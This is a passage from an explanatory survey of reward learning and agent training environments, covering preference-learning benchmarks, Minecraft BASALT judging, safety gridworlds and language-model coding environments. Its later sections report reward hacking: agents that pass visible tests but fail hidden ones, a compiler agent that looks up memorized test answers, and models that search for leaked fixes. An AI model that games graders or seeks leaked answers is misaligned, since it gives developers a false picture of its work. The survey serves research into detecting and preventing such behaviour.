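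| Shortcut with good luck | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Shortcut with bad luck | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | −400 |

The shortcut's average return is −198, so the agent should take the safe route. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for inferring a reward from demonstrations, assumes that an expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp R(\tau)$. This formula makes the lucky shortcut $e^{4-3}\approx2.7$ times as likely as the safe route, because it treats chance outcomes as if the expert controlled them. The method did badly on RiskyPath, but a later version that accounts for chance did well. Preference learning avoids the problem because its reward model scores individual steps instead of whole trajectories.

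The Branching task tests exploration. The agent must make ten correct binary choices in a row, and any mistake leads to a dead end. Only reaching the goal gives a reward. An agent that acts at random reaches it in one episode out of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ on average, and an oracle labels any two clips without the goal as a tie. If each clip were a whole episode, about 998 of the first 1,000 comparisons would be ties. The 2017 preference method did worse on this task than algorithms that learn from demonstrations, which only have to copy the ten choices.

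In InitShift the advantage is reversed. The expert starts at the root of a small tree and always takes action 1, but the learner starts on a branch that the expert never visits, where action 0 earns +1 and action 1 earns −1. Demonstrations give no information about this choice, and several algorithms trained on them did worse than random because they had learned to value action 1. Only preference learning succeeded, because the labeller could compare examples of the learner's own behaviour.

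In NoisyObs, the agent starts in a corner of a grid and earns a reward for staying at the centre. Its observation contains its two coordinates and, by default, 20 random numbers that it has to ignore. Freire and colleagues varied how many random numbers the preference learner received and found that it did better on average with 50 than with 5 or 500. With few random numbers, the results varied widely between runs, and with 500 even the best runs were mediocre. They suspect that some noise helps by keeping the agent's behaviour varied, which gives the labeller more to compare, but that too much noise hides the reward.

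This fits their explanation of why the method explores badly. Suppose the agent reaches an excellent state for the first time halfway through training. The reward model has not been trained on this state, so it assigns an arbitrary score, probably lower than that of a decent state in its training data. The agent therefore learns to avoid the new state, and the labeller gets few chances to correct the score.

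Freire and colleagues tried three repairs, and all of them raised the return on Branching:

- Slowing down the policy's learning, so that its behaviour stays varied for longer, gave only a modest improvement.
- Taking a random action 10 percent of the time when recording clips for comparison gave the most stable results. On every task, the return was similar to the original method's or substantially higher.
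- Rewarding the agent for states and actions that were rare in earlier comparisons helped on Branching but did badly on two tasks with large state spaces, probably because the agent explored too much.

Testing the third repair only on Branching would not have revealed its drawback. However, these tasks are tiny and their labels came from an oracle, so they cannot show whether a method works with images or with real people.

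### Backflips and other goals without a reward

Researchers can also choose a goal for which no reward function exists. After their experiments with hidden rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the same settings to train three new behaviours:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah moves forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
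| Enduro car keeps level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the episode |

The robot's repeated backflips are good evidence that the method can teach a behaviour nobody had written a reward for, since a robot is unlikely to do them by accident. However, the researchers chose the goal, gave the feedback themselves instead of hiring contractors, and judged the results by eye.

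A program could have scored the backflip by counting full turns of the torso that end with the robot upright. This count would be a poor reward for training, because an untrained Hopper would almost never earn a point, but it could be used for grading.

### Minecraft tasks stated in words

The MineRL BASALT competition used goals that are harder to check with a program. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that agents can discover the goals of standard tasks too easily. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so even agents driven only by curiosity, without the game's reward, tend to get high scores. Minecraft players explore and build whatever they like, so there is no single goal for an agent to discover this way.

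The competition had four tasks, each with a short description in English and no reward function. In the 2022 version, the agent saw the screen, used a simulated keyboard and mouse, and pressed Escape when it had finished:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down to one, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and stop where the view makes a scenic picture | 5 minutes |
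| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and give a short tour of it | 12 minutes |

A program can detect whether an agent has poured out a bucket of water, but it can't easily assess whether the resulting waterfall is beautiful, so people graded the agents. A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents in the same Minecraft world and chose the one that did better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, turned these choices into a score for each agent on each task, with an estimate of the score's uncertainty.

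To combine the four tasks, the organizers normalized each agent's score $x$:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' scores on that task. The minimum of 1 keeps tiny differences from deciding the competition. If all the agents build about equally bad houses and $\sigma$ is 0.1, an agent that scores 0.1 above the mean gets 0.1 instead of 1.

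### What the competitions found

The first competition attracted about 300 registered participants, but only ten teams entered all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 for the top three teams, compared with −0.21 for a baseline that copied human demonstrations. The gaps between the three were small enough that a second round of judging could have changed their order. The winning team, KAIROS, came first because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task; its average on the other three tasks was slightly below zero.

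None of the top teams used live human feedback. KAIROS combined a navigation policy learned from demonstrations with hand-written routines, and used a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images to decide which to run. The second team, obsidian, relied entirely on demonstrations.

The third team, NotYourRL, followed the 2018 Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human preferences, so it generated labels by rule. It always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above those of a random policy, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent with it produced no visible improvement, and the team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone. A model could predict most of these labels by recognizing who was playing, without learning what makes a good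 waterfall. The team expected real human feedback to work better.

The 2022 competition drew 63 teams. Participants could start from VPT, a large model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, so their agents could already move around the world. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, published these normalized scores:

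| Player | FindCave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Copying baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
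| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp trained networks to recognize things such as caves and animals, and scripted much of the rest, including fixed action sequences for building pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the situation most like the current one and copied what the human did next.

KAIROS returned with a method that learned a reward from demonstrations and from human comparisons of videos. It did about as well as the copying baseline, as did KABasalt, another team that set out to learn a reward from preferences, and both teams won research prizes for their approach. Their low scores are weak evidence against preference learning, because the rules allowed finalists at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. But the results show that programmers can win a contest for learning from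 human feedback largely by writing the goal into their code.

GoUp's score of 0.73 is not comparable with the 0.67 that won in 2021, because each score depends on the other agents in the pool. The judging became more informative, though. Judges called 80 percent of pairs a draw in 2021, but only 28 to 44 percent in 2022, depending on the task. Better agents may explain part of the drop, but the organizers had also replaced a small group of contractors with online workers who had to justify every choice.

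### Judging new agents against old videos

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released the demonstrations and judgements as a benchmark so that later researchers wouldn't have to repeat this work. It has nearly 14,000 videos (361 hours) of people doing the four tasks, and 3,049 comparisons between 17 players: 13 teams, the copying baseline, a random agent and two human experts. Researchers can record a new agent in the same test worlds and pay people to compare it with the existing videos. The rules require that agents see only the screen, that nobody modifies the environments, and that people do the final evaluation.

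For each pair, the judges also answered more specific questions, which reveal differences that a single score hides. For example, GoUp's agent created waterfalls nearly as often as the human experts but was much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. The questions also help check the judges' answers. A random agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, so high marks for it elsewhere would suggest careless answers.

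*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) uses the 2022 test worlds but replaces the judges with fixed rules. An agent succeeds at FindCave if it enters a cave or ravine, and at MakeWaterfall if it places the water and ends the episode with the waterfall in view. The paper gives fairness as the reason for this change. The rules also make results easy to reproduce, but they remove the part of the task that BASALT's designers had made hard to specify. The waterfall's beauty no longer affects the result, so the weaknesses that judges found in GoUp's agent would no longer matter.

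### Changing the setting to expose the wrong goal

An agent can do well on its training task and still have learned the wrong goal, if the two goals call for the same behaviour there. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) separates such goals by testing the agent in altered versions of the task. A simulated robot pushes coloured shapes around a flat surface, and demonstrations come from only one version. In one task, the robot has to gather all the blocks that match the colour of a marked region and leave the others outside. The test variants include these:

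| Variant | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Positions and angles, slightly | The agent memorized exact movements |
| Colour | Colours of blocks and regions | It learned to fetch one colour, not the matching one |
| Layout | Positions, completely | It learned where to go, not what to look for |
| Dynamics | How the robot and blocks move | It relies on one particular response to its actions |

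A single test that changed everything at once would show that the agent had failed, but not which change was responsible. Toyer and colleagues found that standard imitation methods overfit heavily to the version they were shown. Common remedies, such as training on randomly altered images, helped with changes of appearance but not with changes that called for different behaviour. MAGICAL tests learning from demonstrations, but the same design would suit a policy or reward model trained on preferences. A program scores each episode from 0 to 1, so the tests are easy to repeat.

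*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the agent a deliberately incomplete reward and grades it with a second function, called the performance function, that the agent never sees. In the boat race task, the agent should sail clockwise around a small track. It receives 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per step. An agent that moves off an arrow tile and back gains $3-2=1$ point every two steps, or 50 points in a 100-step episode, the same as for racing properly. The performance function counts progress around the track, so this agent scores zero on it.

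In another gridworld, the agent's task is to water tomato plants, and it receives a reward for each plant that looks watered. If it steps onto a bucket tile, every plant looks watered to it, but the performance function counts only the plants that are actually watered. In a third, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when a supervisor is present, but the performance function subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to exploit all three gaps between reward and performance.

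Leike and colleagues defend grading an agent on something it was never told. They say this is the purpose of the test, because real reward functions are often incomplete in the same way. They suggest learning the reward from people as a possible solution, since a labeller who understands boat racing would prefer the boat that moves forward. But they warn that the tomato problem could remain even with plenty of feedback, because a labeller who sees only what the agent sees would also be fooled by the bucket. If researchers add human feedback on the agent's behaviour in the test environment, the test no longer shows whether what the agent learned generalizes.

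### Choosing a setting that makes answers informative

MAGICAL changes the setting after training to find mistakes, while *CRED* changes it during training to prevent them. *CRED* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(\xi)=w^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$. For a delivery robot, the features $\Phi$ are the length of a route $\xi$ and the distance it covers on each kind of surface. The unknown weights $w$ represent how much the person cares about each feature. *CRED*'s study with 25 people showed that six questions can be enough to learn a simple reward.

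CRED keeps a probability distribution over the weights and chooses each question in two nested steps:

```
repeat:
    propose a setting, such as a map with new road surfaces
    draw several very different sets of weights from the current belief
    for each set, find the best route if those weights were true
    find the pair of these routes whose comparison would reveal most
return the setting and pair with the highest expected information
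```

The expected information is the amount by which an answer $I$ should reduce uncertainty about the weights, measured by the entropy $H$:

$$f=H(w)-\mathbb{E}_I\big[H(w\mid I)\big]$$

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that a person dislikes asphalt or dislikes grass. On a map with only paved roads, the best route is the same in both cases, so asking the person to compare routes doesn't help the robot tell which surface they dislike. If the map has one route over asphalt and another over grass, the person's choice does help. If the person answers according to their true preference 90 percent of the time, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information on average.

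In tests with ten simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 for the delivery robot. Removing either the choice of setting or the comparison of hypothetical weights slowed learning or reduced accuracy. Choosing settings at random was usually worse too, although a version with random routes on random maps was competitive for the delivery robot. People found the routes from this random version harder to judge. In the study with people, the median correlation on the coffee task was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with the random version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

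The method requires a simulator with adjustable settings and a researcher who already knows which features matter. If noise is not among the features, no choice of map will reveal that a person dislikes noisy streets. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every proposed setting requires a new search for routes.

### What it costs to do without a built-in reward

A task without a built-in reward has no score display or survival bonus that could reveal the goal. An agent driven by curiosity might wander into a cave, but it is very unlikely to build a house in the local style. Information about the goal must come from people, but they can supply it outside the learning algorithm, as GoUp did with its scripts. A researcher who wants to test the algorithm alone would have to forbid such scripts or give every competing method the same ones.

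However, grading these tasks is slow and expensive. The 3,049 comparisons in *BEDD* took 273 hours of work, or more than five minutes each, compared with a few seconds for a pair of short clips. This comes to about 16 hours of judging per player, so a researcher who wanted to try 20 combinations of settings would need about 320 hours. A built-in reward would grade them all almost instantly.

The cost also limits what can be concluded from the results. Each team submitted one trained agent per task, so the rankings do not measure how much a method's score would vary between training runs. Even during development, participants could not easily tell whether a change had helped, because they had no reward to check it against. The 2021 competition had a public leaderboard, but it had too few judgements to be reliable, and the competition's final ranking was completely different.

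A hidden scoring program, as in MAGICAL and the gridworlds, is a reasonable compromise when someone can write one. It only has to recognize success after the fact, so it can be much simpler than a reward for training. For goals like making a beautiful waterfall, Milani and colleagues propose automated judges, trained on the human comparisons, to give quick feedback during development. Such a judge is a learned reward model, and developers who keep adjusting an agent to raise its scores may exploit the judge's mistakes. The benchmark's rules therefore still require people to do the final evaluation.

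## Environments for language-model agents

A language model acts in an environment by writing text, which the environment treats as an answer, a command or a request to run a tool. Several groups have reused Gym's reset-and-step pattern to train and test language-model agents on mathematics, programming and web browsing. The prompt usually states the goal, but designers have to hide the solution and the details of the grading.

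### From torques to text

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of environments for language models that closely follows Gym's interface. In one of its games, the agent guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is larger or smaller. The program calls `make`, `reset` and `step` just as it does for the Hopper, but the observations and actions are text. Tools are wrappers, so a programmer can add a Python interpreter or a search engine to any task. A mathematics question then takes several steps, because the model can write code, read the output and try again.

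Researchers have to decide how much text counts as one action:

| One action | Steps in an episode | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A token (a word or part of one) | Thousands | It is hard to say what reward each token deserves |
| A complete reply | One per turn | Each turn can have its own reward |
| The whole interaction | One | All turns share one reward, and slow solutions cost nothing |

In a number-guessing game where only a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, an agent that finds the number on turn 6 gets $0.9^5\approx0.59$, and one that needs 12 turns gets $0.9^{11}\approx0.31$. If the whole game is treated as one action, both get 1. Liu and colleagues trained a small model with different discount factors and found that lower ones led to shorter games, approaching the $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ turns needed when repeatedly halving the range.

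### A software task from issue to reward

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how designers usually build programming environments. They find a reported problem, or issue, that the developers of a public project have already fixed, restore the code to its state before the fix, and keep some tests hidden for grading. In an invented example, a date library wrongly rejects 29 February 2024:

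| Call | What the agent sends | What it gets back | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reset` | – | The issue, the code and a list of tools | – |
| `step` 1 | A search for the function that checks dates | A file name and line number | 0 |
| `step` 2 | A command to run the existing tests | 40 passes | 0 |
| `step` 3 | An edit to the leap-year rule | Confirmation | 0 |
| `step` 4 | The finished change | The end of the episode | 1 or 0 |

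The grader then runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and should pass after the fix, while tests in the second group passed before and must still pass. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the standard reward for such tasks, which is 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise. If the groups contain 2 and 40 tests, a change that passes 41 of the 42 earns 0, the same as leaving the code unchanged.

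Such a sparse reward can still train an agent if some attempts succeed. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, runs several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The algorithm makes the text of attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

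Agents also have to learn when to stop. In the early training runs in *SWE-Master*, some agents kept writing and revising their own tests and never submitted a solution. They received a reward of 0 even when they had made progress, and training eventually collapsed. The developers solved this by forcing a submission and adjusting the reward.

Web tasks follow the same pattern but are harder to reset. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) compares WebArena with SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that each run in their own container (an isolated copy of the software the task needs). In WebArena, all tasks share private copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit, so a comment posted during one task could affect the next. WebArena's developers recommend running the tasks one after another.

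### Four ways to share an environment

Lacoste and colleagues count more than 300 benchmarks for agents, many of them little known because they are so difficult to set up. Four projects standardize different parts of the work:

| Project | What it standardizes |
|---|---|
| GEM | The reset-and-step loop, with tools as wrappers |
| OpenEnv | How to package an environment, run it as a server and connect to it |
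| verifiers | The division between the tasks, the program that runs the model and the machine it runs on |
| CUBE | How to wrap an existing benchmark, declare the hardware it needs and list it in a registry |

An OpenEnv environment runs in a container, and the training program calls `reset`, `step` and `state` over a network. According to Hugging Face's *Concepts*, a step returns an observation, a reward, metadata and a single `done` flag, like the one Gymnasium split in two. Inside the server, the reward is also a field of the observation object, so code that copied the whole object into the model's prompt would show the agent its reward.

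OpenEnv currently calculates rewards inside the environment. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) describes plans to let other libraries define rewards, which would make it easier to replace a built-in reward with a learned one.

The verifiers library suits agents that control their own loop, such as OpenAI's Codex. As Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* explains, a server between the agent and the language model records every message. When the agent has finished, a reward function reads the record. For a set of addition problems, the function is short:

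```python
@vf.reward
async def exact_match(self, trace):
    return float(trace.last_reply == str(self.data.answer))
```

The reply "14" to the question "What is 7 + 7?" scores 1, but "14." with a full stop scores 0. Liu and colleagues warn that their mathematics scores depend on the grading code and are comparable only with each other.

CUBE combines Gym's functions with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a language model list and call the available tools. CUBE requires every package to include a scripted agent that solves a few sample tasks with a reward of 1.0. This test shows that the grader accepts a correct solution, but not that it rejects a wrong one. In March 2026, CUBE had only nine benchmarks.

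### Tests, reward models and rubrics

The reward for a language-model agent usually comes from a programmed check, a reward model or a written rubric. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a programmed check wherever one is possible, because it is fast, nearly free and gives the same result every time. Developers can also work out exactly what the check rewards.

For open-ended questions, where no program can check whether a reply is helpful, developers use a reward model trained on human comparisons. It is much like the reward models for robots and Atari games, except that people compare written replies instead of video clips.

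A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular task, which a second language model uses to mark the agent's work. For software issues, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) gives weighted criteria such as changing the right files, making the right kind of edit, avoiding repeated useless checks and staying within a budget of steps. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies the method to medicine and science. Agents did best overall when the marking model read the whole rubric and gave one score. Adding up fixed weights gave developers more control but could be brittle. Rubrics were more accurate when written with the help of reference answers.

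The categories overlap. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that a rubric is a programmed check if a program can check all of its criteria. In OpenEnv's code, "rubric" means any component that calculates a reward.

*SWE-RM* (2025) compares a test-based reward with a learned one. Its reward model scores a software agent's work without running tests, so it can give different scores to two failed attempts that both earn 0 from the tests. Training with this model raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points (15 of 500 tasks) over training with tests alone. The tests still provided the final grade, much as the built-in return does for a robot trained on preference labels. However, SWE-RM predicts whether an attempt solves the issue, not which attempt a person would prefer, so the result is not evidence for learning from human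 comparisons.

Rubrics can also score unfinished work. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a method called CER stops each attempt after 40 steps and uses a rubric score as the reward. Training with CER tended to be more stable, use less text and produce better agents than training with the alternatives tested.

Some developers combine scores from a model with scores from a program. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how an environment will respond. A second model marks each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a score between 5 and 25. For some predictions, a program also runs a check and gives 25 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The paper combines the two scores in a ratio of 9 to 1 and describes the program as an anchor against reward hacking. If the ratio means weights of 0.9 for the model's score and 0.1 for the program's,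 a prediction with an average mark of 4 gets 20.5 if it passes the check and 18 if it fails. Passing the check then adds 2.5, while raising the average mark by one point adds 4.5, so higher marks from the second model could more than make up for a failed check.

### Leaked answers and exploited graders

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides cheating by agents into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a newer version of the code it has to repair. This resembles the score display in Atari. In grader gaming, a form of reward hacking, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring, for example by adding code that only handles the tests.

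Visible tests make grader gaming easier. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system, each with two sets of tests. The agent could see and run the first set, which checked features separately. The hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test required both in one query. Zhao and colleagues measure exploitation by the gap

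$$\Delta=\text{share of visible tests passed}-\text{share of hidden tests passed}$$

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. The gaps averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks needing more than 25,000. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

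Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking because the instructions required the features to work together. But lack of skill may explain part of the gap, since an honest programmer can also write parts that don't fit together, and weaker models had larger gaps. In one unmistakable case of reward hacking, an agent asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

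Gui measured models' attempts to find leaked answers. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, worked on 20 difficult software tasks, three times each. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked internet access, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. More models tended to search on the harder tasks. The baseline model's only flagged action was inspecting installed software, which was a normal part of that task.

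Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment did not examine their training. Some attempts may be more innocent, since programmers often consult newer versions of a project and Gui doesn't mention telling the models not to. Earlier audits cited in the paper found that naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced such searches.

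Leaks can also distort published scores. Gui cites an analysis by the programming-software company Cursor, which found that one leading model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful attempts. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the code's history and the web.

### Which precautions carry over

The rule about withholding `info` applies to CUBE, which lets designers put the correct answer or the grader's source code in that field to help a language model diagnose an agent's failures. The program that runs the agent must therefore remove this information before passing anything to the agent.

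Masking is less reliable here than in Atari, where the agent sees only the masked image. An agent with a command line chooses where to look, and a designer may not foresee every place where an answer could remain. It is safer to keep the tests and the answer off the agent's machine until the agent has finished than to hide them there. Prime Intellect's library can also rewrite the results of some tools before the agent reads them. Removing every trace of the answer protects the score, but agents may still search for it, as Gui's models did when there was nothing to find.

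Fixed-length episodes are usually unnecessary if the agent gets one reward at the end. A constant error in that reward changes every episode's return by the same amount, whatever its length, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. The bias seen in CartPole reappears if the agent gets a reward on every turn, or if some attempts receive no score. If a reward model gives poor solutions −1 and a missing submission counts as 0, the agent scores higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a poor solution. *Qwen-AgentWorld* avoids this kind of incentive by giving 0, which is below the lowest valid score of 5, when the marking model fails to return a valid score.

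A programmed grader doesn't adapt to exploits during training, just as the frozen reward models that Atari agents exploited didn't, so someone has to look for exploits separately. CAISI recommends reading records of the agents' actions. Hidden tests provide another check, as a withheld built-in reward does, but only if developers don't use the results to choose or train the agent.
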